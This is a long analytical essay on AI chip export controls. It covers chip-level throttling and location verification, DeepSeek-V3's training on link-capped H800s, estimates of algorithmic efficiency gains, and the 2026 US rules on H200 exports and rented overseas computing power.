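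In a 2024 essay, Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power and AI policy, urged caution about chip-enforced mechanisms in general, because attackers might get round them and because computing power is only a rough guide to what an AI system can do. The first concern applies mainly to adjustable limits, and the second more to fixed ones, which nobody can correct when the relationship between computing power and capability changes. In a later commentary for CNAS, Heim and Janet Egan argued that the United States should rent AI chips to China rather than sell them. The owner of a rented chip can withdraw it at any time, without a special circuit.

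### Slowing a chip while it runs

Most of these proposals focus on who may change a limit, with less detail on which part of the chip would slow down. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) tested several options with two colleagues at Princeton University. They simulated an A100 running matrix multiplications typical of language models and reduced its resources one at a time, down to an eighth of the normal level.

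The recommended controls act on the chip's short-term storage. Three affect the L2 cache, which all the cores share, and one affects the smaller memory inside each core. The table shows the loss of speed at the tightest setting and the number of extra flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit.

| Control | Processing a prompt | Generating a reply | Extra flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
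| Slower response from L2 cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Lower output rate from L2 cache | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Less access to memory inside cores | 63% | 17% | None |

An A100 has tens of billions of transistors, so the added circuitry is negligible. The slowest control took about 80,000 clock cycles, or 57 microseconds, to reach full effect. The cache controls slowed language-model work far more than they slowed six other kinds of program, including graphics and scientific computing. Disabling whole cores, as Nvidia did for the RTX 4090D, slowed nearly everything.

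Ma and Forzani intend these controls to stop an AI system that misbehaves, and contrast them with export caps, which slow a chip permanently. They assume that nobody can alter the circuits, which is reasonable for a misbehaving program but doubtful for a government with a laboratory. They also do not specify who would trigger the controls. An outside authority would need to sign its commands, which again raises the problem of protecting a key.

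The effect also depends on how many requests the chip processes together in a batch. Slowing the cache's response sharply cut the simulated chip's speed with small batches but barely affected it with large ones, where the size of the cache mattered instead. If a chip had only one permanent control, its owner could probably recover some speed by changing the batch size.

### Limits that expire and limits that only tighten

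A limit could also be partly fixed. The designs considered here come from analyzing how known components might work together, not from published plans.

A chip with a cap designed to lift by itself after three years would need a reliable way to tell the time, and its owner could tamper with an ordinary clock. Counting clock cycles, as Petrie's permits do, is safer because the owner can't make the chip run much faster than its normal speed. Three years is about 1.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> cycles for an A100. The chip could blow one fuse for each month's worth of cycles and restore its full speed after the thirty-sixth. Time spent switched off wouldn't count, so the cap might last longer than planned but hardly ever shorter. Because blowing fuses would loosen this cap, an attacker who learned to blow them could end it early.

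An expiring cap suits a government that wants to keep a rival a certain distance behind, since a three-year-old chip is usually well behind the newest ones, but not one that wants to keep a particular capability out of reach. Setting the expiry date also requires guessing future policy. If the A800's link cap had lasted one year, the links on the first chips would have returned to full speed in late 2023, just after BIS had decided that even the capped version was too capable.

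A limit that could only be tightened would use fuses held in reserve. Ma and Forzani's cache control has eight settings, so a chipmaker could connect it to seven fuses, each of which would remove another eighth of the cache when blown. No key could raise the limit again. However, someone who stole the key could permanently slow an entire data centre, whereas the victim of a similar attack on firmware could eventually repair the damage.

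Someone would also have to make owners accept the tightening. A regulator could refuse to renew a chip's permit until the owner had blown the next fuse, but that requires the kind of remote control that Chinese officials and Nvidia both objected to. Fuses in reserve help only when thresholds fall, so they would not have helped computer buyers in the 1990s, when thresholds kept rising. A limit that can only be tightened is probably best suited to a treaty between rivals who each fear that the other will loosen its limits and who both have the right to inspect the chips.

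### Quantities that age slowly

Another approach is to limit a quantity whose importance changes little over time. Caps on computation become less effective because the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it (Sytsma, 2026, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*). Limits on links between chips weaken as developers learn to train models with less communication. A limit on memory bandwidth may last longer for inference, but smaller models and larger batches reduce how much a chip must read from memory for each reply.

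O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to have less effect on location checks and licensing than on limits to the size of a group. Better algorithms don't make a chip's location or its owner's identity a worse measure. But a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what, since someone in China can rent a chip in Singapore over the internet. Still, a rule about where a chip may be needs revision only when policy towards a country changes, while a performance threshold also needs revision whenever the technology changes. The one proposal that Congress was close to enacting at the end of 2026 also deals mainly with location.

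### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS, the original bill gave exporters 180 days after its passage to equip chips under 3A090, and under a related entry for computers, with a way to verify their location. The Commerce and Defense Departments would then study further mechanisms, including features that slow a chip down, and could require them within two years. The bill set no performance limit, and it barred features that could disable a chip without due process.

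A chip can help prove its location by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is within a certain distance. CSIS estimates that the necessary firmware would cost under $1 million, and that 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It also reports critics' objections that owners could falsify the results, that many data centres have no outside connection, and that hardware changes take two to three years rather than six months.

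The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. By then the draft also allowed companies to comply through inspections or written statements, which need no change to the chip.

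The Chip Security Act became much more likely to pass in early December 2026, when Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it to the annual defence bill along with two other export-control measures. One of these, the AI Overwatch Act, would block the sale of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the defence bill included all three measures. The Chip Security Act was not yet law, but Congress was on course to pass it within days.

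## How better algorithms changed what a capped chip can do

While policymakers worked on new kinds of limits, engineers with capped chips were learning to lose less performance to the old ones. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. The company trained the model on 2,048 H800s, whose NVLink connections Nvidia had cut to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek (2024) reports that the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and test runs. In the company's own tests, the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time.

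### How DeepSeek worked around slow links

DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts", meaning that most of its parameters sit in blocks called experts and each token uses only some of them. In a typical layer, a token uses eight of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. Only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are used for any one token. This reduces computation but adds communication, because DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, and the chips have to send each token's data to its experts and back. Without further measures, a chip would have spent about as long on this communication as on its calculations.

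DeepSeek's main remedy was to calculate and exchange data at the same time. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, divides the work into small pieces and feeds them through the model's layers from both ends. While a chip calculates with one piece, it sends and receives data for another. In the earlier example, a training step took 35 milliseconds on H100s and 43 on H800s, with arithmetic taking 28 milliseconds on both. With perfect overlap, the whole step would take 28 milliseconds on either chip. The cap would not slow training as long as the exchange took no longer than the arithmetic.

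The overlap took up to 20 of each H800's 132 processing units away from calculation to handle communication. DeepSeek also gave up tensor parallelism, in which each chip holds a slice of every layer. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the company's engineers, explains that the method was too inefficient over the slower NVLink. Its loss is the clearest effect of the cap on the run. The engineers instead assigned different layers to different groups of chips, and saved enough memory elsewhere to do without tensor parallelism.

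DeepSeek also limited each token to experts in at most four servers. In practice, NVLink on the H800 carries about 160 gigabytes per second in each direction inside a server, while each network card between servers carries 40 to 50. A token whose eight experts were in eight different servers would cross the network eight times. Under the limit, the network delivers one copy to each of at most four servers, and NVLink passes it on to the right chips.

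That rule moved traffic from the network between servers, which Nvidia had not slowed, to the NVLink connections within each server, which it had. This made sense because even the capped NVLink was three or four times as fast as the network. DeepSeek calculated that NVLink could serve each token an average of 3.2 experts per server without causing delay, more than the two per server needed by a token that visits four servers.

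### No matching run on uncapped chips

DeepSeek did not train the same model on H100s, so its results cannot show how much the cap still slowed training. The cluster averaged about 390 trillion operations per second per chip, a fifth of the H800's peak at 8 bits. Chips always fall short of their peak, and nobody outside the company can say how much of the shortfall came from slow links.

Many of DeepSeek's savings would have worked equally well on an uncapped chip such as the H100. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design cut the computation per token to about a tenth of that for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. The company also did most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Zhao and colleagues present the eight fast network cards in each server as compensation for the slower NVLink, but Nvidia's own H100 servers also have eight.

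The number of chips may have limited DeepSeek more than the speed of the links between them. DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that the company installed just over two thousand because of "policy and regulatory constraints". The H800 had needed an export licence since late 2023.

A cap on arithmetic speed is much harder to work around than a cap on link speed. Better scheduling can let chips exchange data while they compute, but it can't shorten the computation itself. The H20 has full-speed links but less than a sixth of the H800's arithmetic speed. If arithmetic speed were the limiting factor, 2,048 H20s would have needed about a year for the work that the H800s did in 57 days. To finish sooner, the owner would have to buy more chips or find a method that needs fewer operations.

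Better algorithms can partly offset limits on memory bandwidth. To generate a token for one user, DeepSeek-V3 reads about 37 gigabytes of parameters at one byte each, while Llama 3.1 405B would read 405 gigabytes. The saving shrinks when the chips serve many users at once, because different tokens need different experts (the parts of the model used only for some tokens), and the chips have to read most of them. Two other techniques help in that case. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its record of each conversation to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama, and it predicts an extra token at each step, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

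### Training across distant sites

Other research reduces how often groups of chips need to communicate. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. In tests with eight groups and models of up to 400 million parameters, DiLoCo matched ordinary training with about 500 times less communication. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on chips across three continents.

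Training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and training DeepSeek-V3 took about 60 times as many. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is more than 1,600 times as many as INTELLECT-1 took. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think developers will probably never be able to use large numbers of home computers to train models that are very powerful for their time. Linking a few large data centres is much easier.

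These methods do little to offset a capped NVLink, because the chips inside each group still exchange data at every step. They matter more for rules about how many chips are in one place, such as the 2022 rule on Chinese supercomputers, because a company that can train across ten sites has less need to gather its chips at one site.

### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older one. If a model needs 10<sup>22</sup> operations to reach a score that used to take 10<sup>23</sup>, the gain is tenfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also measures how much capability rises when the amount of computation stays the same. The owner of a capped chip can use the gain to get the same result sooner or a better result in the same time.

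Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article from a group that tracks AI trends, describes two ways to estimate how fast algorithms improve. The simpler one is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least computation, and measure how fast that amount fell. This often leaves only a handful of models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after the similarly capable Grok 4 and used about a fifth of the computation, a pace that would improve efficiency 244-million-fold in a year. The other way is to fit a statistical model to hundreds of AI systems, but the result depends on assumptions, such as that all developers have equally good methods at any given date.

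The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho, who also wrote the Epoch AI article, and colleagues. They found that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. From 2012 to 2023, that adds up to a gain of about 22,000 times.

Newer estimates differ widely. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the gains over the same years from individual inventions and could account for a 3,360-fold improvement, or about 2.1-fold a year. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They found that methods shared across the industry had improved efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of that period, or roughly 3.5-fold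 a year.

Algorithms for training and inference can improve at different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the rate for inference from the falling price of using openly available models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines that result with three estimates for training to get an improvement by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

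The highest figures come from studies of recent models. Epoch AI's best guess is a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers only how quickly later models reach a level others already reached.

### One capped chip after five years

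Suppose an owner keeps a chip for five years and always uses the best methods available. The number of identical chips, still running the original methods, that it would take to match it is:

chips matched = 2<sup>months ÷ halving time</sup> = 2<sup>60 ÷ 8</sup> ≈ 181

With a halving time of eight months, one chip does the work of about 180. The next table shows the same calculation for the other estimates.

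| Estimate | Improvement per year | Chips matched after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 41 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 100 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8× | 181 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 3.5× | About 500 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 100,000 |
| MIRI | 60× | 780 million |

Small differences between estimates become very large when compounded over five years. Tadepalli's range alone runs from 8 chips to about 24,000. The last row is best read as showing why a short period of rapid catching up should not be projected over the life of a chip. Developers who follow others can copy methods and learn from the leading models' answers, but they can't keep catching up at that speed once they are close behind.

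Even the slower rates make a large difference. If the computation needed halves every eight months, a developer could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training after five years in the same 57 days with 11 H800s instead of 2,048. If efficiency improves 2.1 times a year, it would take 50. These estimates count only arithmetic. Eleven H800s together have 880 gigabytes of memory, too little to train a model of 671 billion parameters in the usual way, so the new method would also have to make the model smaller.

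### Whether small clusters gain as much

The calculation also assumes that a better method saves the same share of computation in small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced after 2017. They trained small versions of both at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with computation, from about 8 times at a low level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. Most of the smaller improvements they tried, such as better ways of encoding word order, saved about the same share at every size.

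Extending the trend to the scale of large 2023 models gives an estimated 352-fold gain from the change of design alone. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which also matters more in larger runs, adds another 3.7-fold gain. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. For runs of only 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the whole decade's progress might have been about 20-fold. At that pace, after five years one chip would do the work of only four or five chips running the older algorithms.

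This does little to reassure a government worried about large companies. A single A100 at full speed performs 10<sup>16</sup> operations in about half a minute, and training DeepSeek-V3 took about 370 million times as many. A company that owns thousands of capped chips works at a scale where the large gains apply, while small groups with a few smuggled chips would benefit less.

The Transformer result does give a reason to doubt the 180-fold figure for chips sold since 2022, because their owners already used Transformers and cannot gain from that change again. Gundlach and colleagues show how much measured efficiency gains depend on the starting point. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage when compared with ordinary Transformers.

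Epoch AI has its own doubts about the study because the experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and at less than 10<sup>17</sup> for LSTMs, while the conclusions concern runs of up to about 10<sup>23</sup>. The experiments also left out most gains from better training data and from the later stages of training, which Epoch AI thinks are large. The estimate of 3.5 times a year from Mertens and colleagues is probably a better guide for chips sold since 2022, because all their models date from that period. It may still be somewhat high, because it rests on one multiple-choice test, MMLU-Pro, and developers can tune their models to do well on popular tests.

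Some of the gains also depend on other developers' chips. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training computation. Estimates of efficiency usually count only the small model's training. So when a developer trains a good model on capped chips with little computation, it may have learned from a larger model trained on uncapped chips elsewhere.

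Discovering new methods also takes computation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the rate of discovery depends on how much computation researchers have for experiments. If that is right, export limits slow a rival's own research, but they don't stop the rival from using methods that others publish.

### Fixed capabilities and a moving frontier

Owners of uncapped chips can use the same methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of rising efficiency: an access effect, in which more developers can afford a given capability, and a performance effect, in which each developer can achieve more with the computation it has. In the paper's example, the developer with the most computation reaches a new capability first. By the time a developer with a moderate budget reaches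 it, the first has much more advanced capabilities.

The leaders also keep adding chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about five times a year. If that continued for five years, a leading developer would use 3,125 times as much computation. A rival with a fixed stock of capped chips would get the same 180-fold gain from better algorithms, but its computation relative to the leader's would fall to 1/3,125 of what it was.

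Mertens and colleagues found a similar pattern in the models themselves. Computation explains 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models, whose training runs grew about 5,000-fold over the period. Better methods mattered much more for less capable models. Among major developers, the computation needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell by a factor of 50.

For an absolute reason, such as preventing a particular weapon design, a cap therefore only buys time. If a cap makes a fixed number of chips *k* times slower, it delays any given result until algorithms have improved by the same factor:

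delay = halving time × log<sub>2</sub> *k*

The next table applies this to the H800 and the H20, comparing each with the H100. The two H800 rows use the earlier training example, one with less time spent exchanging data and the other with more.

| Cap | Slowdown | Halving every 8 months | 2.1× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800, light exchange | 1.24× | 2.5 months | 3.5 months | 1 month |
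| H800, heavy exchange | 1.59× | 5 months | 7.5 months | 2.5 months |
| H20, arithmetic | 6.7× | 22 months | 31 months | 10 months |

By this measure, the link cap delayed a Chinese developer by a few months at most, and the H20's far stricter cap by about two years. Both delays are shorter than the time a chip usually stays in use. A buyer can also avoid these delays by buying more chips.

If a limit is meant to keep one side ahead, it matters whether a new method helps both sides equally. A method that halves the arithmetic speeds up both chips by the same factor, so the H20 stays 6.7 times slower than the H100. DeepSeek's overlap of communication with computation helps the H800 more than the H100, because the H800 had more waiting time to remove. In the training example, perfect overlap closed the gap between those two chips completely. Faster links can also open a new gap. Zhao and colleagues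 calculated that DeepSeek-V3 could generate a theoretical maximum of 67 tokens per second for one user over ordinary network cards, but about 1,200 on a newer Nvidia system that joins 72 chips with fast links.

Aarne and Petrie argue that thresholds can stay useful as algorithms improve, because whoever has the most computation will stay ahead and can use their better models to defend against weaker ones. International rules would then only need to cover the "ever-moving frontier", and governments would keep renegotiating the thresholds as the technology changed.

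This argument is convincing for some dangers but weak for others. A company with a better model can find and repair flaws in its software before an attacker with a weaker model finds them. But a better American model does nothing to stop a rival from simulating a nuclear weapon, and BIS gave such work as one reason for the chip controls. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that limits on computation would probably stop working once a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

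That point could be years away. An H100 working at 40% of its 8-bit peak performs about 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in a year, 1/4,000 of a run of 10<sup>26</sup>. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every eight months, one chip could do the equivalent of such a run in a year after eight years of progress. If they cut it by a factor of 2.1 each year, that would take eleven years of progress. It would take longer if small runs gain less from new methods, as Gundlach and colleagues believe. The H800 would take as long as the H100, because its cap does not affect work on a single chip.

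### The argument that hardware thresholds are futile

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) draws a much stronger conclusion, that export controls based on hardware thresholds do not work. Its main example is Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent released in November 2024 and which, according to Tencent's published description, used H20s. The training code partly supports this. It relies on a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and a form of direct data transfer that Nvidia reserves for data-centre chips. Only a few chips meet these requirements, but they include both the H20 and the H100.

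Tencent used several techniques to improve performance on its chips. Hunyuan-Large is a mixture of experts, like DeepSeek-V3, and Microsoft software divided the model's parameters and other training data among many chips so no single chip had to hold them all. The H20's large memory also helped. Gupta and colleagues expect Nvidia to keep producing chips just below each new threshold and Chinese developers to keep finding ways to use them.

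The Tencent example is weaker evidence than Gupta and colleagues claim. All these techniques also work on uncapped chips, so they do not show that Tencent closed the gap with American developers. Gupta and colleagues also credit the H20 with three-quarters of the H100's performance. That is close to the result of a general benchmark, but the H20 has only 15% of the H100's performance in the matrix arithmetic that dominates training. Tencent would have needed several times as many chips as a developer with H100s, or several times as long. It has not published how many chips it used or how long training took.

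Chinese buyers evidently did not regard capped chips as equivalent to uncapped ones. Gupta and colleagues themselves found Tencent researchers using A100s and H100s for other models, and they describe a black market in both. Legal workarounds also continued after October 2023, since the H20 was one and sold in very large numbers. Aarne and Petrie therefore oversimplify when they take the spread of smuggling after that date as a sign that the revised thresholds covered the right chips, on the grounds that illegal workarounds had replaced legal ones.

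Gupta and colleagues are more convincing when they describe a limit set in software. Nvidia's driver for the RTX 4090 stopped the cards from exchanging data directly, which made them less useful in clusters. In 2024 Tiny Corp, an American startup, published a modified driver that restored the function. Nobody has done the same for the H800's links. Better software reduced the effect of the H800's cap but could not remove the cap itself.

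One proposed alternative to ever tighter thresholds is for the US government to identify the uses of AI that threaten public safety, write tests for them, and train its own models on restricted hardware to see how well a rival could do. This would be useful even to supporters of thresholds, because it would show when a capped chip had become able to do something the cap was supposed to prevent.

### Thresholds in law

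Several laws set thresholds for the computation used to train a model, and governments can change these thresholds without any change to hardware. Under the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties, such as testing it for dangers. The European Commission can amend the figure, and the Act lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. The Commission can also classify a model that falls below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is capable enough. DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, would have needed such a decision to be included.

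The threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup> when Ansari reviewed it in 2026. Whether it should rise or fall depends on its purpose, as it does for chips. If the computation needed to reach a given capability halved every eight months, matching a 10<sup>25</sup> model would take about 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> by December 2026, 28 months after the Act came into force. To stay at the same capability, the threshold would have to fall to that figure. The largest training runs, growing fivefold a year, would have become 43 times bigger over the same period, so to keep pace with them the threshold would have to rise to about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The Act defines the capabilities it covers by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold.

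American thresholds have changed faster, though for political reasons. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and told the Commerce Department to update the criteria regularly. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. A California law adopted the same figure later that year, and from 2027 a state department must advise each year whether the law's definitions need updating.

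A legal threshold is easy to correct, but it works only where a government can make developers obey it. The European Commission can demand information from a company that offers its model in Europe, but not from a Chinese military laboratory that trains a model for its own use. A fixed limit in the laboratory's chips would still slow its work, though better algorithms would let the same chips do more each year.

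## 2026: higher chip thresholds and a limit on whole data centres

The United States changed its chip rules twice in 2026. In January, BIS made it possible for Chinese companies to buy chips much faster than the ones Nvidia had slowed down for them. In November, it began to restrict the total computing power that a data centre outside the United States provides to Chinese companies. A limit built into a single chip cannot control that total.

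### The January rule

Since 15 January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to export a chip to China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Before that, it reviewed them with a presumption of denial. The thresholds in 3A090 stayed the same, so every chip that had needed a licence still needed one. In 2022, by contrast, Nvidia could sell the A800 to China without a licence.

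The Bureau of Industry and Security names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of eligible chips. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has a larger and faster memory. The table compares several chips with the two limits. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H200's.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,039 | Yes |
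| H100 and H800 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is only 0.4% below the TPP limit, so BIS probably set the limit to include it. The H200 is about a quarter below the limits on both measures.

The rule sets no limit on a chip's interconnect bandwidth. An exporter has to declare the bandwidth, and a laboratory checks that the chip does not exceed the declared figure. The H200's NVLink runs at 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice the speed of the H800's.

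### What the rule meant for chips Nvidia had already slowed

The rule covers the H200 and its equivalents "as well as less advanced chips", and both the A100 and the H100 are within its limits at full speed. A Chinese company that bought H800s in 2023 could therefore apply three years later for H200s with the same arithmetic speed, 43% more memory bandwidth and uncapped links. A step in the earlier training example would take about 35 milliseconds on the H200s, but still 43 on the company's H800s.

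The capped chips can hardly benefit from the new procedure, because it ties exports to American sales. The total TPP of a model exported to China may not exceed half the total that American customers have received since the model went on sale in the United States. The rule identifies a model by a set of specifications that includes interconnect bandwidth, so as worded it treats the H800 and the H100 as different products. If American customers had bought a million H100s, Nvidia could apply to send 500,000 H100s to China. But Nvidia made the H800 for China and sold almost none in the United States, so the H800's allowance is close to zero. The A800 might have a small allowance because PNY sold the A800 workstation card in the United States.

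So a cap on links, which exempted a chip from the 2022 rule, now makes the chip harder to export. The 2026 rule also does little for companies in China that want to sell their A800s or H800s, because BIS still presumes it will deny transfers within China and shipments to China from third countries.

The same condition leaves chipmakers little reason to design new capped chips for China, since a chip without American customers has no export allowance. According to the rule's summary, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, although the amended regulations do not repeat this. The B30A, the proposed Blackwell chip for China, would not have qualified anyway, because its TPP was over 28,000.

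A quota based on sales adjusts without a new rule, but it is tied to one model rather than to the best chip available. Once American customers stop buying H200s, the number that Nvidia may send to China will stop growing too. The quotas for different models are also cumulative, so Nvidia could apply to export half of its American total of H200s and, separately, half of its American total of H100s.

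Most of the remaining conditions concern supply and use. An applicant must show that the exports will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity from American customers. The conditions exclude military and weapons uses. The applicant must also list any intended cloud customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A Chinese cloud company that receives the chips needs BIS's agreement to pass models trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application. A laboratory can confirm a chip's speed before it leaves the United States, but BIS has to rely largely on the buyer to keep promises about what it does afterwards.

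### Approvals, deliveries and Nvidia's withdrawal

BIS approved buyers much faster than chips arrived. By mid-July 2026 the telecommunications company ZTE had joined Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance on the list of approved customers, though the Chinese government had the final say (Ferreira, 2026, *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200*). The same week, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

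China then began to grant import licences case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, which could together do as much arithmetic as about 670,000 H20s. But most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland, in Hong Kong according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, which adds that Hong Kong lacked the electricity to run them.

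James thinks the H200 arrived too late for Nvidia because Chinese-made chips had already taken over the market. If so, the policy of keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips had largely failed before the United States offered them a chip as capable as the H200.

Nvidia announced in November that it would stop selling H200s to China. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive that month, then returned on 23 November. His return gave some reason to expect a reversal, because he had earlier lobbied President Trump to let Nvidia ship some chips directly to China, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) doubted that earlier policy would return, writing in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis dated 4 December, that "the status quo is not coming back". In early December it was unclear whether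 Nvidia would resume the sales. The January thresholds had not changed, so the number of H200s reaching China depended more on Beijing and Nvidia than on the chip's specifications.

### The November limit on rented computing power

A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one abroad. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing capacity over a network did not count as an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. TechSpot reports that Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. Because the chips never entered China, they did not need a performance cap.

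The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to certain companies. These have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, at one data centre or across several linked ones.

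The limit applies to the use of a chip as well as its sale. If a data centre in Malaysia starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold years after it bought its chips, its operator then needs a licence. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS decides licence applications case by case. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users, but TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* notes that anything generating text, images, video or code does not qualify for the exemption.

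Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of the individual chips, so the number that fits under the threshold follows from a division:

H200: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H200s to Chinese companies without a licence. One more would take the total to 12,000,656, which is over the limit. The next table gives the result for other chips.

| Chip | TPP | Largest number within the limit |
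|---|---|---|
| A100 or A800 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100, H800 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 573 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 333 |

Capped links bring no advantage here either. An H800 uses as much of the allowance as an H100 but, in the training example, does about a fifth less work in the same time.

The cluster of 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3 had an aggregate TPP of 32.4 million, 2.7 times the limit. The limit restricts the speed of computation, not the total amount. At the same efficiency, 757 H800s, few enough to stay under the limit, could do DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours of work in 153 days instead of 57. If better algorithms have halved the computation needed every eight months since the model came out in December 2024, those 757 chips could achieve the same result in 19 days by December 2026.

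BIS justified the rule mainly on absolute grounds, arguing that models trained or run on this much computing power could support work on weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Keeping a given capability of that kind out of reach would require lowering the 12 million figure as algorithms improved. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 2027, so the figure could change within months, as it could for the two-part test of 2022.

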